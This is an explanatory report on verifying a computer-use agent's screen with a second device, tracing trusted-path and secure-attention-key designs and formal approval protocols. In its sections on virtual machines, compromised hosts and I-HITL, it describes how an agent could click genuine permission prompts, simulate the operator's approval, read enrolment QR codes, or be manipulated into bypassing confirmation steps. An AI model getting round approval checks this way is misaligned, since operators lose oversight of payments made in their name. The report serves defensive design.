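# Using a second device to verify what a computer-use agent's screen shows: camera supervision and its origins in trusted-path security

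## The problem: an agent, a screen and a computer that may be wrong

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a desktop or browser through the same graphical interface people use, by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. The operator is the person the agent acts for and who is responsible for its actions. The host is the computer whose screen and input the agent uses.

An operator who hands over a task wants to know that the agent carried it out on the screen and did not do something else. The host is a poor place to check this, because an attacker may have taken it over or the agent may have misread its display. Security researchers have long proposed using a second device in such situations, often a phone, that either watches the host's screen through a camera or asks the operator to confirm an action. The proposals assume that whoever controls the host does not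 also control the second device. Most of that research is about protecting people who do their own typing. As of December 2026, no published system appears to point a second device's camera at the screen of a computer-use agent, so anyone judging the idea has to rely on the older work and on recent studies of agent security.

### Agents in people's accounts

Agents that spend money on someone's behalf became ordinary consumer products in the autumn of 2026. Meta released its Muse assistant in the United States and Canada on September 8. Six weeks later, more than 10 million people had set one up and a quarter of them used it daily, according to company figures that Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. OpenAI's competing assistants, called Dots, can browse, send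 email and buy things through accounts the user connects. They can also sign in to websites with credentials from a password manager, Ortiz (2026) wrote in *Dots opens up*. On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots are now on by default for enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

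In October 2026 CBS News reported in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that banks had detected personal agents at work inside customers' accounts. Some agents had attempted transactions that breached bank policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports that by November major US banks were warning customers that they could be financially responsible for an agent's mistakes. If banks hold to that position, the operator has a direct financial reason to want a check.

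An agent can also reach a shop or a bank without a screen, through a direct connection between programs, and Meta's adoption figures do not separate the two routes. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for such connections. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, told analysts she expects agents to stop "attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human", though according to Osmonbekov, she also expects uneven adoption among businesses. Checking the screen matters for services that offer no such connection or have not yet agreed to let agents use one.

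### The agent's loop

Suppose the operator asks an agent to send 250 euros to Jana Novak, at an account whose number ends in 4417, through the website of the operator's bank. The AI model behind the agent cannot press a key. It produces text, and an ordinary piece of software, here called the agent program, turns that text into mouse and keyboard events on the host. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, lays out the cycle, which for this transfer would run roughly as follows:

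1. The agent program sends the model the task and a screenshot of the bank's transfer form.
2. The model returns one or more actions, such as a left click at a pair of coordinates inside the amount field, followed by an instruction to type "250".
3. The agent program carries out those actions on the host, in order, and captures a new screenshot.
4. The model examines the new screenshot and returns the next actions. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer with no action in it.

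Google and OpenAI document nearly the same cycle. OpenAI's *Computer use* compares the agent program to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". Every picture the model receives and every click it requests passes through this one program.

The model may not check the screen between actions. In Anthropic's current version, it can return a batch, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot, and a single batch can complete a multistep action. Anthropic therefore advises developers who want human confirmation to request it before each action in the batch. It also warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking the result.

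A click in this system is a pair of numbers, and the numbers mean nothing without the picture they refer to. Anthropic counts coordinates in pixels of the screenshot, starting from the top left corner. The screenshot is often smaller than the real screen, because the model accepts images only up to a certain size. Anthropic's sample code takes a screen of 1512 by 982 pixels and limits of 1568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. The factor by which the agent program must shrink the picture is then

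scale = min(1, 1568/1512, √(1,150,000 / (1512 × 982))) ≈ 0.88

and the model receives an image of 1330 by 864 pixels. If the bank's "Confirm" button lies at (600, 500) in that image, the agent program has to divide both numbers by 0.88 and click at about (682, 568) on the real screen. A program that omits the division clicks 82 pixels too far left and 68 pixels too high, where the form may have a different button or nothing at all. Mismatches between the coordinate space and the image the model actually receives are the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026). Shrinking also destroys detail: a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840 by 2160 screen comes out about 5 pixels wide at 1280 by 720. Small digits in an account number would suffer in the same way, unless the model uses the separate zoom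 function that Anthropic provides for fine print.

Companies specify click coordinates differently. Google's *Computer Use* places every click on a 1000 by 1000 grid, whatever the shape of the screen, so on a 1280 by 720 screen, (500, 300) means the pixel at (640, 216). In Anthropic's scheme, with a screenshot of the same size, (500, 300) means the pixel at (500, 300), which is 140 pixels further left and 84 pixels lower.

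An auditor cannot tell from the log entry "click (500, 300)" whether the agent pressed "Confirm" or "Cancel". The auditor also needs the screenshot the model was working from, the coordinate convention, and the state of the screen when the click landed, which can differ from the screenshot. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* that agents plan from static snapshots and generally do not check again before acting. Typed text has the same weakness. The characters "250" go to whichever field has keyboard focus, and they are an amount only if that field is the amount field.

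### Shown, entered and executed

The transfer to Jana Novak leaves three separate traces, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from treating them as one. The first is what was shown to the operator on the screen, which was 250 euros, Jana Novak and an account ending in 4417. The second is what was entered, meaning the clicks and keystrokes that the agent sent to the host. The third is what was executed, meaning the payment that the bank carried out.

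In a normal transfer, all three agree. They can differ for several reasons, some of them innocent. The operator might approve a form that shows 250 euros, and the agent might then go back to correct a field and accidentally add a zero, so that the input no longer matches what the operator saw. Or the page might respond slowly and the agent might click "Confirm" a second time. A bank without a safeguard against duplicates would then pay 500 euros, although the screen only ever showed 250. Malicious software in the browser can also send the bank a different request, even when the agent enters exactly what the operator saw.

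A camera pointed at the screen provides evidence of what was shown. It records the visible effects of keystrokes, such as digits appearing in a field, but not the keystrokes themselves, so a fuller account of what the agent entered has to come from the agent program or the operating system. Only the bank knows first-hand what it executed. The question is whether a separate device that watches the screen can confirm that the agent's inputs match what the operator saw, and how strongly such a match suggests that the bank did the same.

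A camera also needs a physical screen to film, and the agent may not have one. In Anthropic's reference design, the desktop is a virtual display inside a container, a sealed-off environment with its own software, and the agent program reads the picture straight from memory. OpenAI gives instructions for a similar setup with a remote viewer. A camera can film such a desktop only if someone opens a view of it on a real monitor, and the computer driving that monitor is then another machine that could alter the picture. A camera is simplest to use when the agent works on the operator's own desktop computer with the monitor switched on.

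### Three threat levels

How much a second device can establish depends on what has gone wrong. Security researchers call a component honest when it does what its design specifies, and compromised when an attacker has altered or taken control of it. The table lists three cases of increasing severity, with the part that each of the other participants has to play. The remote service, here the bank, and the second device are honest in all three.

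| Threat level | Second device | Operator | Remote service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest host, agent that errs | Reads an accurate screen and compares it with the task | States the task and answers requests for confirmation, which arrive unaltered | Carries out the request it receives, which agrees with the screen |
| Compromised agent program, honest operating system | Reads the screen without relying on the agent program's screenshots, log or summaries | Gives no weight to an approval request that comes only through the agent program | Carries out any valid request, including one the operator never saw |
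| Fully compromised host | Obtains the payment details from the bank and displays them itself | Reads the details on the second device and approves or refuses there | Sends the details by a route that avoids the host, and waits for the answer before paying |

At the first level, nobody has tampered with the computer and the agent makes a mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may produce incorrect coordinates or click the wrong one of two similar elements. Deliberate deception by a web page also belongs here, provided the attacker controls only content. Jones and colleagues study an attacker of this kind, who can plant text, files or misleading page layouts in front of the agent but cannot compromise the agent platform or the model. The host still displays the page faithfully and delivers every click where the agent program sent it. A second device is useful at this level mainly as an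 independent reader, but it is not strictly necessary, because another program on the same uncompromised host could take its own screenshots and make the same comparison more cheaply.

That changes once the agent program is compromised, such as through a tampered update. The program can then give the model an old screenshot, click somewhere other than where the model asked, and keep a log in which everything looks correct. It can also defeat the most common safeguard, which is asking the user to confirm risky actions. OpenAI tells developers to have the agent ask the user immediately before confirming any financial transaction, and Google's system marks risky actions as requiring confirmation. In Google's design, the developer's application has to display the question and act on the reply. A compromised agent program can skip the question, or ask about 250 euros for Jana Novak and then do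 something else.

A camera avoids this trap because it photographs the monitor. But even an uncompromised operating system draws the windows that programs request, so a compromised agent program could cover the bank's real form with a lookalike window. The camera would then accurately read the fake form. Operating-system designers faced this problem decades before AI agents, and addressed it with the trusted path, a direct connection between the user and the system's security functions that, in NIST's definition, "cannot be imitated by untrusted software".

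An attacker who has fully compromised the host controls the operating system, the browser, the display and the input. The agent types 250 and Jana Novak's account number, and the screen displays both. Meanwhile, the browser sends the bank an order for 2,500 euros to an account ending in 9052, then draws a confirmation page for the 250 euros the operator expects. The operator, the agent and the camera all see the same false display. Comparing what was shown with what was entered will reveal no mismatch, because the attacker changed neither. Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend running the agent in an isolated container. This protects the operator's other files, but it doesn't protect this payment if the compromise is inside the container, where the agent is logged in to the bank.

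The bank cannot be relied on to notice either. The order arrives in a valid session with the customer's own credentials, and Jones and colleagues found that the systems receiving an agent's actions cannot reliably distinguish them from the user's. Banks built their fraud and identity controls for human customers, and *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry leaders described this weakness at a banking conference in June. The operator needs to see the order as the bank received it, sent out-of-band, meaning over a channel separate from the one under suspicion. A text message from the bank to the operator's phone is out-of-band, but the same message in the host's browser is not, because the attacker can rewrite it there.

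## Trusted path and the secure attention key

A program can steal passwords by drawing a convincing login screen. On a shared computer, an attacker needs only an ordinary account to start such a program and leave it running for the next person. Microsoft's *Interactive logon*, a guide to a Windows security setting, warns of this kind of Trojan horse. A web page in full-screen mode can do much the same. The victim can't detect the fake by looking more carefully, because an ordinary program can draw the same pixels as the real login program. A trusted path avoids the problem by letting the user reach the genuine system through an action that other programs cannot intercept.

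### The Orange Book's requirements

The idea became a formal requirement in the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, which the US Department of Defense (1985) used to grade computers for handling classified information. The grades run from D, for systems that fail every higher class, up to A1. Much of the grading concerns the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold.

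The requirement for a trusted path begins at class B2, where the system must give the user a trusted path to the trusted computing base for initial login and authentication. Only the user may open this path. Class B3 extends the requirement to any occasion when the user needs a definite connection to the trusted computing base, such as changing the security level of a session. The path must also be logically isolated from other paths and "unmistakably distinguishable" from them. For the 250-euro transfer to Jana Novak, a B2 path would protect only the password the operator uses to log in to the computer. A B3 path could also carry a confirmation of the payment, but only if the trusted computing base itself requested one, and bank forms run in browsers, which are outside the trusted computing base.

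B3 is also stricter about the size of the trusted computing base, which must be small enough for evaluators to analyse and test. Its designers must leave out code that isn't needed for protection.

The 1985 text is inconsistent about who may open the path. At B3 it is "a user of the TCB", but at A1 it is "a user or the TCB", although A1 adds no new features to B3. NIST's current definition lets either the user or the system's security functions activate the mechanism. If the system can open the path unasked, a user may face a trusted-looking screen that he did not request, and he must again judge it by its appearance. NIST's definition also has the user communicating "through an input device", which suits a person at a keyboard better than a software agent.

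### What happens when the user presses the key

The usual way to open a trusted path is a secure attention key, a key or key combination that only the trusted computing base can receive. Johri and Luckenbaugh (1990), in *Trusted path mechanism for an operating system*, set out how to build one in a patent that IBM filed in 1988 for AIX, its version of the Unix operating system. It works as follows:

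1. The user presses the key. The keyboard driver, which belongs to the operating system's kernel, recognises it before any application does. If the combination takes several keystrokes, the driver holds back the initial one until the sequence breaks off or times out. Otherwise a program could spot the sequence halfway through and put up a fake response.
2. The kernel sends a signal that terminates every program attached to the user's terminal. The fake login program dies, and so does everything else. In the patent's example, the user loses a spreadsheet and a database program along with the Trojan horse hidden in the latter.
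3. The kernel removes every process except one, called init, from the list of those allowed to use the terminal's keyboard and display. Init is the ancestor of all other processes on a Unix system, and the design treats it as trusted.
4. The kernel cuts any connections to the terminal that programs elsewhere already had open. On a shared Unix machine, a program started from terminal B could be reading the keystrokes at terminal A, and the termination signal in step 2 would not have reached it.
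5. Init makes a copy of itself and replaces the copy's contents with a trusted shell, a program for entering commands that is part of the trusted computing base. The user can now change a password, for example, without anyone listening. When the user leaves the trusted shell, init starts an ordinary session again.

If the user presses the key at the login prompt, init starts a fresh login program instead of the trusted shell.

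### Linux and Windows

Later systems kept the key but disagreed about what to do with the programs already running.

| Mechanism | What opens it | What happens to running programs | What the user reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's design for AIX | A key or combination of the user's choice | The kernel ends those at the terminal and cuts off the rest | Trusted shell, or a new login program |
| Linux kernel key | A combination the administrator defines, such as Ctrl+Alt+Pause | The kernel kills all that have the console open | A restarted login screen |
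| systemd's key for Linux | Ctrl+Alt+Shift+Esc | They keep running but lose the keyboard, mouse and screen | The login screen, if the desktop software supports it |
| Windows key | Ctrl+Alt+Delete | They keep running on a separate desktop | Windows' own secure desktop |
| Windows elevation prompt | The system, when a program wants administrator rights | They keep running on a separate desktop | A permission prompt, normally on the secure desktop |

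The Linux kernel's key is the closest to IBM's, but it kills programs without revoking access. Morton (2001), in *Linux Secure Attention Key (SAK) handling*, calls it "an undefeatable way" of killing programs that pose as login screens. Lennart Poettering, a developer of systemd, which manages services and logins on many Linux systems, disagrees. He points out that a user with access to the console can have another program reopen it after the kill and carry on. IBM's design prevents this by revoking access as well as terminating programs. Morton writes that he does not know why people say the Linux key is not a "true SAK", but the missing revocation may be the reason.

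The kernel's key is also crude. It kills any background service that has left the console open, including the program that handles the mouse in text mode. According to Poettering, it can even kill the system's first process if that process is writing a status message, which crashes the whole computer. His project released a replacement in December 2024 (*Systemd 257 released*, 2024). The login service continuously monitors the input devices, whichever session is in the foreground, and sends a signal requesting a secure login dialog when it detects the key combination. The program that draws the login screen has to act on that signal, and when Poettering described the feature, the various Linux desktops had yet to add support. An administrator can also turn the feature off.

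Windows uses Ctrl+Alt+Delete because the combination had long restarted the computer, so no existing program used it for anything else, a Microsoft engineer explains in the comments to *Why is control alt delete the secure attention sequence (SAS)* (2005). The Windows component Winlogon registers the combination when it starts, before any application can, according to Microsoft's *Initializing Winlogon*. It then creates separate desktops that share one physical screen, keyboard and mouse. Applications run on one, and Winlogon keeps another for itself and switches to it when the user presses the keys. A logged-on user's programs have full access to the application desktop only, as Microsoft's *Responsibilities of Winlogon* describes, so they cannot draw over the login dialog or click on it.

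According to Microsoft, Windows uses the same protected desktop to ask for the user's permission when a program requests administrator rights. This prompt appears without the user pressing the secure attention key, so an ordinary program can imitate it by filling the screen with a picture of a dimmed desktop and a prompt for the administrator's password. The program gains no rights by doing so, but it may obtain the password. Other programs can't interfere with the real prompt, but the user still can't tell it from a fake just by looking.

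### What the key establishes

A user who presses the key and gets a response knows that the program now on the screen is the operating system's own. The key protects users only if the kernel has not been compromised and they remember to press it. Morton writes that users "need to be taught" to press it before logging in, and a Windows setting lets administrators stop requiring it.

The key does not show whether an ordinary window is truthful. If a compromised agent program has covered the bank's form with a lookalike, the operator can press Ctrl+Alt+Delete, see the real secure desktop, cancel, and return to the same lookalike. IBM's version would have removed the lookalike, but it would also have closed the browser and lost the half-finished transfer, and the operator could not pay Jana Novak from a trusted shell. The operating system could not verify the form in any case, because it has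 no information about what a correct transfer looks like.

On a fully compromised host even the narrow guarantee is gone, since the key press goes straight to software the attacker controls.

### Can an agent press the key?

The secure attention key was designed for a person at a keyboard. An agent sends artificial keystrokes, so whether it can produce the key sequence depends on where those keystrokes enter the system.

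An agent program that runs as an ordinary application inside a Windows session cannot simulate the secure attention sequence by default. Microsoft's *SendSAS function (sas.h)* describes a command that can, if the computer's security policy allows it. The caller must be either a service (a background program that Windows manages) or an application with a special accessibility attribute, a digital signature and a place in a protected folder. If the administrator does not configure the security policy, only accessibility programs already running on the secure desktop qualify, according to a copy of the policy text in *Disable or enable software Secure Attention Sequence*.

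However, administrators change the policy because people who work on a Windows machine remotely also need Ctrl+Alt+Delete, and their keystrokes arrive through software. Teradici's *Enable Software Secure Attention Sequence (SAS)*, the documentation for a remote-desktop product, tells administrators to let services send the sequence, because remote users cannot send it otherwise. An agent working through such a connection could presumably send it too. Anyone who relies on the key as a barrier to an agent should therefore check this setting first.

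An agent can send the secure attention key more easily when it controls a virtual machine from outside. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, including its keyboard. Virt-manager, a Linux program for running virtual machines, has a menu that sends Ctrl+Alt+Delete into the machine. *Add Ctrl+Alt+Shift+Esc key command for logind's SecureAttentionKey* (n3rdopolis, 2025) added a menu entry for systemd's new combination. The operating system inside receives these key presses through its simulated keyboard and has no obvious way to distinguish a person's from a program's.

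The secure desktop does not keep such an agent out either. Winlogon shields the desktop from programs inside the session, but an agent outside the session takes screenshots from the virtual display and sends clicks to the virtual mouse. It can read a genuine permission prompt and click "Yes" as a person would, so a "Yes" no longer shows that the operator agreed.

The operator may find it harder to use the secure attention key than the agent does. If he watches the virtual machine in a window on his own Windows computer and presses Ctrl+Alt+Delete, his computer intercepts the keys. This gives him a trusted path to his computer and does not affect the virtual machine the agent is using.

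### A trusted path beneath the operating system

All of these keys open a trusted path to the operating system, so they don't protect the user when an attacker controls that system. Researchers have responded by ending the path in a smaller component.

One possible way to provide a trusted path is to use a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath the operating system and controls its access to the hardware. It can shut the operating system out of the keyboard and display while the user deals with one small trusted program. Zhou, Gligor and colleagues published a design of this kind for ordinary PCs in 2012. If the agent runs inside the operating system, such a path could put a confirmation window on the operator's usual monitor that neither the agent nor malicious software could cover or click.

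Dhar, Ulqinaku and colleagues, in *PROTECTION* (2020), a paper on a rival approach, object to the amount of code the user has to trust. Some hypervisors come with a mathematical proof that they work correctly, but most of those offer only minimal features. One with enough features for everyday use, they argue, could be as large as an operating system, and they also consider hypervisors hard to deploy. The user also has to know that the hypervisor is running. A compromised operating system can draw a perfect copy of the confirmation window, so the user needs evidence from outside the screen.

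### A handheld that supplies the input

A separate device avoids part of this problem because the user can see and touch it. *Securing a Remote Terminal Application with a Mobile Trusted Device*, by Oprea, Balfanz and colleagues, describes a system for people who use a public computer to reach their own computer at home. To illustrate the risk, the paper cites a man who installed keystroke-recording software in thirteen Kinko's copy shops in Manhattan and collected more than 450 online banking passwords. In the proposed system, the public terminal shows the home computer's desktop, while every click and keystroke comes from a handheld organiser that the user brings and plugs in.

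The handheld and the home computer first set up an encrypted connection, on which each proves its identity with a certificate, and they derive a shared secret *ms* from it. The handheld gives the terminal a one-time password. With this the terminal opens its own connection to the home computer and receives the picture of the desktop. The home computer discards any mouse or keyboard events that arrive from the terminal and obeys only those from the handheld. Even the picture is on loan. The system divides time into intervals of about a minute, and during interval number *i* the home computer encrypts the picture with the key

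Kᵢ = SHA-1(ms ‖ i)

where SHA-1 is a function that scrambles its input irreversibly and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The handheld computes the same key and passes it to the terminal at the start of each interval. When the user unplugs the handheld and leaves, the keys stop coming and the terminal loses the picture.

Oprea and colleagues found that the system transferred 428 kilobytes while a user opened an email program, then wrote and sent a message. They estimated that an ordinary encrypted remote desktop would have needed at least 382 kilobytes, which puts the extra traffic at 12.1 percent at most. They did not measure delays, and they concede that typing a long message on the handheld is cumbersome.

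The larger weakness is that the terminal, although it cannot send clicks, can show a false picture and trick the user into clicking on the wrong thing. Oprea and colleagues acknowledge this threat but call it "mostly theoretical", because a targeted attack would need software that could interpret the picture, identify the objects in it and alter them intelligently. That judgement was fair when people carried pocket organisers, but it no longer is, because the models behind computer-use agents can interpret screenshots and attackers can use them too.

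They did try a remedy similar to the one this report covers. The handheld displayed a small true copy of the area around the mouse pointer, which the user could compare with the terminal's screen. The handheld was too slow for this to work well, and they doubted that people would find it usable. A modern phone would be fast enough, but people might still find the method hard to use.

Under this scheme, an agent running on the terminal could read the desktop but not click on anything, because the home computer would discard its input.

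### Why input and output need protection together

Dhar and colleagues show how a false display can corrupt input even when the input is protected. If a device signs every keystroke, the host cannot change any of them, but it can display 10 when the user types 100. Thinking that he missed a key, the user adds another zero. The signed record then reads 1000, although every keystroke in it is authentic. An agent would be just as vulnerable, because it too corrects its typing according to the next screenshot. If it typed "250" and saw "25", it might well add a zero, and the bank would receive an order for 2,500 euros.

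The mouse needs protection as well. If a device guards only the keyboard, a compromised host can click the submit button before the user has finished filling in the form.

The ProtectIOn system therefore puts a small computer, called the IOHub, between the host and its monitor, keyboard and mouse. Suppose the bank's transfer page uses ProtectIOn. The bank's server signs a description of the sensitive part of the form, and a script on the page turns the signed description into a QR code, which the host displays as part of its normal picture. The IOHub intercepts that picture on the cable to the monitor, reads the code, checks the signature and draws the real form over the code, so the operator sees only the form. The host has no access to the form that the IOHub draws.

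When the operator moves the pointer onto the form, the IOHub dims everything around it, hiding misleading text elsewhere on the screen. It handles clicks and keystrokes itself instead of passing them to the host. When the operator submits the form, the IOHub signs the values and emulates a keyboard to type the signed data into the page's script, which forwards it to the server. The server rejects anything without a valid signature, so the host, which relays the data, cannot alter it unnoticed. A random number in each form prevents the host from reusing an old submission.

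If the aim is only to keep the data correct, the user doesn't have to do anything unusual. Keeping the data secret is harder, because the host can imitate the whole effect, including the dimming, and wait for the user to type a password into the imitation. To prevent this, Dhar and colleagues bring back the secure attention key. For Windows users they suggest Ctrl+Alt+Delete, which the IOHub would intercept before the operating system does.

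The prototype consisted of a Raspberry Pi, two smaller circuit boards and a video converter, and cost about $140. It delayed keystrokes by 170 microseconds and mouse movements by 250, too short for a user to notice. Processing a video frame took 21.76 milliseconds, most of it spent looking for the QR code, and the converter limited full high-definition video to 25 frames per second. The code written to handle the display, USB and encryption runs to about 6,300 lines, compared with 25 million for the Chromium browser. The slimmed-down Linux on the Raspberry Pi adds another 122,000 lines, so the operating system still makes up about 95 percent of the counted code that the user has to trust, though it is far smaller than a PC's.

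ProtectIOn assumes an honest server, monitor, keyboard and mouse, and an IOHub that no attacker has reprogrammed or opened up. Its designers leave hardening the device to others. Each website must also mark its sensitive fields and add server support, and a compromised host can always block the service by not displaying the code. The evidence for dimming comes from an earlier study of deceptive web pages, in which the technique was effective 98 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent without protection. Dhar and colleagues expect a similar result for their system but did not test it on users.

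An agent on the host could not complete a protected form, because its clicks do not come from the mouse attached to the IOHub and its screenshots would show a QR code where the operator sees the form. It could navigate to the transfer page, but the operator would have to enter the amount and account number. This protects the payment well but loses much of the convenience of having an agent. Someone could get around the restriction by running the agent on another computer, plugging that computer into the IOHub as if it were a keyboard and mouse, and capturing the picture on its way to the monitor. The IOHub would then sign whatever the agent typed, because its signature shows only which socket the input came through.

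Dhar and colleagues also considered a much simpler design, closer to watching an agent's screen. Whenever the user clicked to submit a form, a trusted device would take a screenshot, sign it and send it to the server, which would read the labels and values from the image. They rejected this design because the host could mislead the user with false labels and restore the correct form just before the screenshot. The image might also expose private information from other windows, and an attacker could craft a picture that image-recognition software misreads. Recording video would help with the timing, they write, but the host would have to upload large amounts of data and the server would have to analyse it. A phone that filmed the monitor and analysed the video itself could avoid the upload, but an attacker could still try to fool its image recognition.

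## Which channels a second device needs

A phone beside the monitor can protect the payment to Jana Novak only if the right messages can pass between the phone, the operator and the bank. Two formal studies identify those messages. Both assume that the attacker controls the host completely, which is the most severe of the three threat levels. Both leave out the details of particular products and model only who can send messages to whom, and whether the attacker can read or forge those messages.

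### Four parties and four kinds of link

Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015), in *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, draw the situation as a diagram with four nodes: a human, a compromised computer, a remote server and a trusted device. For the transfer, these are the operator, the host, the bank and the second device. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can send messages to the second. No arrow joins the human and the server directly, because a person needs equipment to reach a server. The links come in four kinds:

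| Link | Can the attacker read messages? | Can the attacker insert false ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | Yes |
| Secure | No | No |

Every link to or from the compromised computer is insecure. Basin and colleagues treat the links among the human, the device and the server as secure. The operator uses the device-to-human link when he reads the phone's display and the human-to-device link when he types on the phone. The human in the model has unlimited memory and can compare, join and split messages and make up random values, but he cannot encrypt or sign anything in his head.

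### What is impossible and what suffices

If the human and the device have no direct link in either direction, no protocol can carry an authentic or a confidential message between the human and the server, even with extra links between the device and the server. Both the device and the server can then reach the human only through the compromised computer, so the proof can treat them as a single party. Every message between that party and the human crosses insecure links, so the attacker can pose as either side to the other. Basin and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a device that receives messages but never sends any, such as a camera that only records.

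They allow one exception. If the human and the server already share two secrets, the human can send one to stand for the other. Each pair works only once, because the compromised computer can read whatever the human types. In practice people would read these secrets from a printed sheet, which counts as a device in the model.

Once a link to the device exists, much more becomes possible. For the operator to send the bank an authentic message of his own composition, the diagram needs:

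- a path from the operator to the bank, which may run through the host;
- a link between the operator and the device, in at least one direction;
- at least one link into the device and one out of it.

With the path reversed, the same conditions let the bank tell the operator authentically which order it received. Keeping the operator's message secret from the host is harder, because he must enter it into the device and the device needs a path to the bank. A payment order needs authenticity more than secrecy, so the weaker conditions for authenticity are the ones that matter here.

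Those conditions do not require the operator to enter anything into the device. Basin and colleagues give an example in which the device has a small display, receives data from the computer and holds a key *k* that it shares with the server. Applied to the transfer, it works as follows:

1. The operator types the payment *m*, 250 euros to the account ending in 4417, into the host. The host passes it to the device.
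2. The device displays *m* with a code, h(*k*, *m*), that nobody can compute without *k*.
3. The operator checks that the payment is the one he wants and types the code into the host.
4. The host sends *m* and the code to the bank, which computes the code again and compares.

If the host gives the device a payment of 2,500 euros to the account ending in 9052, the operator sees the wrong payment on the device at step 3. If the host changes the payment after that, the code no longer matches. Basin and colleagues confirmed this with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols automatically. An agent could take over step 1, because the protection comes from a person reading the device at step 3.

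Even a sheet of paper can serve as the device if the possible messages are fixed in advance. In one voting scheme, each voter receives a sheet with a secret code for every candidate and types only the code for their choice. A bank could do the same for a few regular payments, but not for an arbitrary amount to a new payee.

### Approval when an agent controls the host

The 2015 model covers a person who has something to send. With an agent, the order usually comes from the agent and the person only approves it. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case. The title is short for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", a human approval step that the agent cannot take over even if it controls the host. The paper's diagram has the same four parties, labelled H for the human, P for the platform or host, S for the service and T for the trusted device. The analysis assumes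 no keys shared in advance. It also grades each of the device's links separately instead of treating them all as secure, so it can distinguish a phone with a trustworthy display from one with only a button.

An approval protocol in their model has three parts. In *Enroll*, the service obtains a verification key *vk*. In *Approve*(*m*), the parties exchange messages and the service obtains a proof π that the human approved the message *m*. *Verify*(*vk*, *m*, π) returns 1 if the proof is valid. The human has approved *m*, written H.Approved(*m*) = 1, only if he received a request for *m* and agreed to it.

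The central requirement is approval-binding. For every message *m*\* and proof π\* that the attacker can produce,

if Verify(*vk*, *m*\*, π\*) = 1, then H.Approved(*m*\*) = 1.

The attacker in this definition runs the host, interferes with every link as far as its grade allows, and starts as many approval sessions as he likes for messages he chooses. He also decides which requests the human agrees to, so the guarantee must hold for every pattern of decisions. He is active during enrolment too, and may try to register his own key. The definition also requires completeness, meaning that honest approvals succeed when nobody interferes, because otherwise a bank that refused every payment would meet the definition.

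No protocol meets both requirements if the only parties are the human, the host and the service. Suppose a bank used one. The agent knows the protocol, so it can run a program inside the host that answers every message as the protocol specifies for the operator. The agent starts an approval session for 2,500 euros to the account ending in 9052 and sends the request to this simulated operator, which approves it. The bank receives exactly what it would receive after a genuine approval, so by completeness it must accept, even though the real operator never saw a request. Breckenridge and colleagues also showed experimentally that attackers can manipulate agents built on many current models into bypassing commonly used approval steps.

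A trusted device makes approval-binding possible if it has suitable links. Write ℓ(X→Y) for the grade of the link from X to Y, and abbreviate the grades to auth, conf and sec. According to the paper's Theorem 7, a complete and approval-binding protocol exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

(i) ℓ(T→H) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(H→T) ∈ {auth, sec}

(ii) ℓ(S→T) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(T→S) ∈ {auth, sec}

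The device must be able to show the human something the attacker cannot read, or receive from the human something the attacker cannot forge. It must also be able to receive a secret from the service, or send the service something the attacker cannot forge.

The two alternatives in condition (i) require different procedures. If the human has an unforgeable link to the device, he sends it the message he approves, and the device signs it. If he has only a private display, the device shows him the message with a fresh random code, and he types both into the host. The device signs the message when it receives the matching pair from the host. If an attacker puts a false request on the display, the device won't sign it because it has no record of the accompanying code.

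A display that the attacker can read but not falsify is not enough if the human answers through the host, because the agent could read the code and type it in itself. A phone that mirrors its screen to the host would have this weakness even if nobody had tampered with the phone.

### How the bank knows the key is the phone's

Condition (ii) applies to enrolment as much as to the payment. The bank has to learn the phone's verification key, and an agent on the host may try to supply its own. Many authenticator apps are set up by scanning a QR code on the computer's screen, and this would be an obvious way to pair a phone that watches a screen, but an agent can read the code too. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that the agent could then generate the app's one-time passcodes itself or, with some other apps, enrol its own key in place of the phone's.

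Key attestation defends against this. The phone generates the key pair in protected hardware, which issues a certificate for the new key that the bank can trace back to the maker of the device or its operating system. Google introduced the feature in Android 7.0. Before that, according to Google's *Key and ID attestation*, remote servers could not reliably verify that a key was in hardware, and the phone's key-storage software accepted whatever the hardware's driver reported. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to check that the chain of certificates ends in one signed with Google's attestation root key, and that the certificate gives one of Android's two hardware security levels.

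The bank needs assurance that the phone holds the key and that no attacker has a copy. Breckenridge and colleagues work out what each type of key achieves:

- Without attestation, the links between device and service count as insecure, however honest the operator is.
- An attested key that its owner can extract, for example as a backup phrase, satisfies condition (ii) if the operator is honest. An operator who wanted to avoid approving payments could give the key to the agent.
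- An attested key that nobody can extract satisfies condition (ii) even if the operator would like to hand over his approvals.

Android's attestation can also cover the last case. Google's *Implement hardware-backed attestation for digital credentials* describes a hardware-signed report that a key "cannot be exported or cloned".

Attestation does not establish whose phone it is, because an attacker's phone would pass the same checks if it were genuine. Breckenridge and colleagues treat linking the person to the device as part of setup, which the operator might do by enrolling the phone before the agent takes control of the host. A bank can do without attestation if it writes a key into a card itself and delivers the card by a route that avoids the host.

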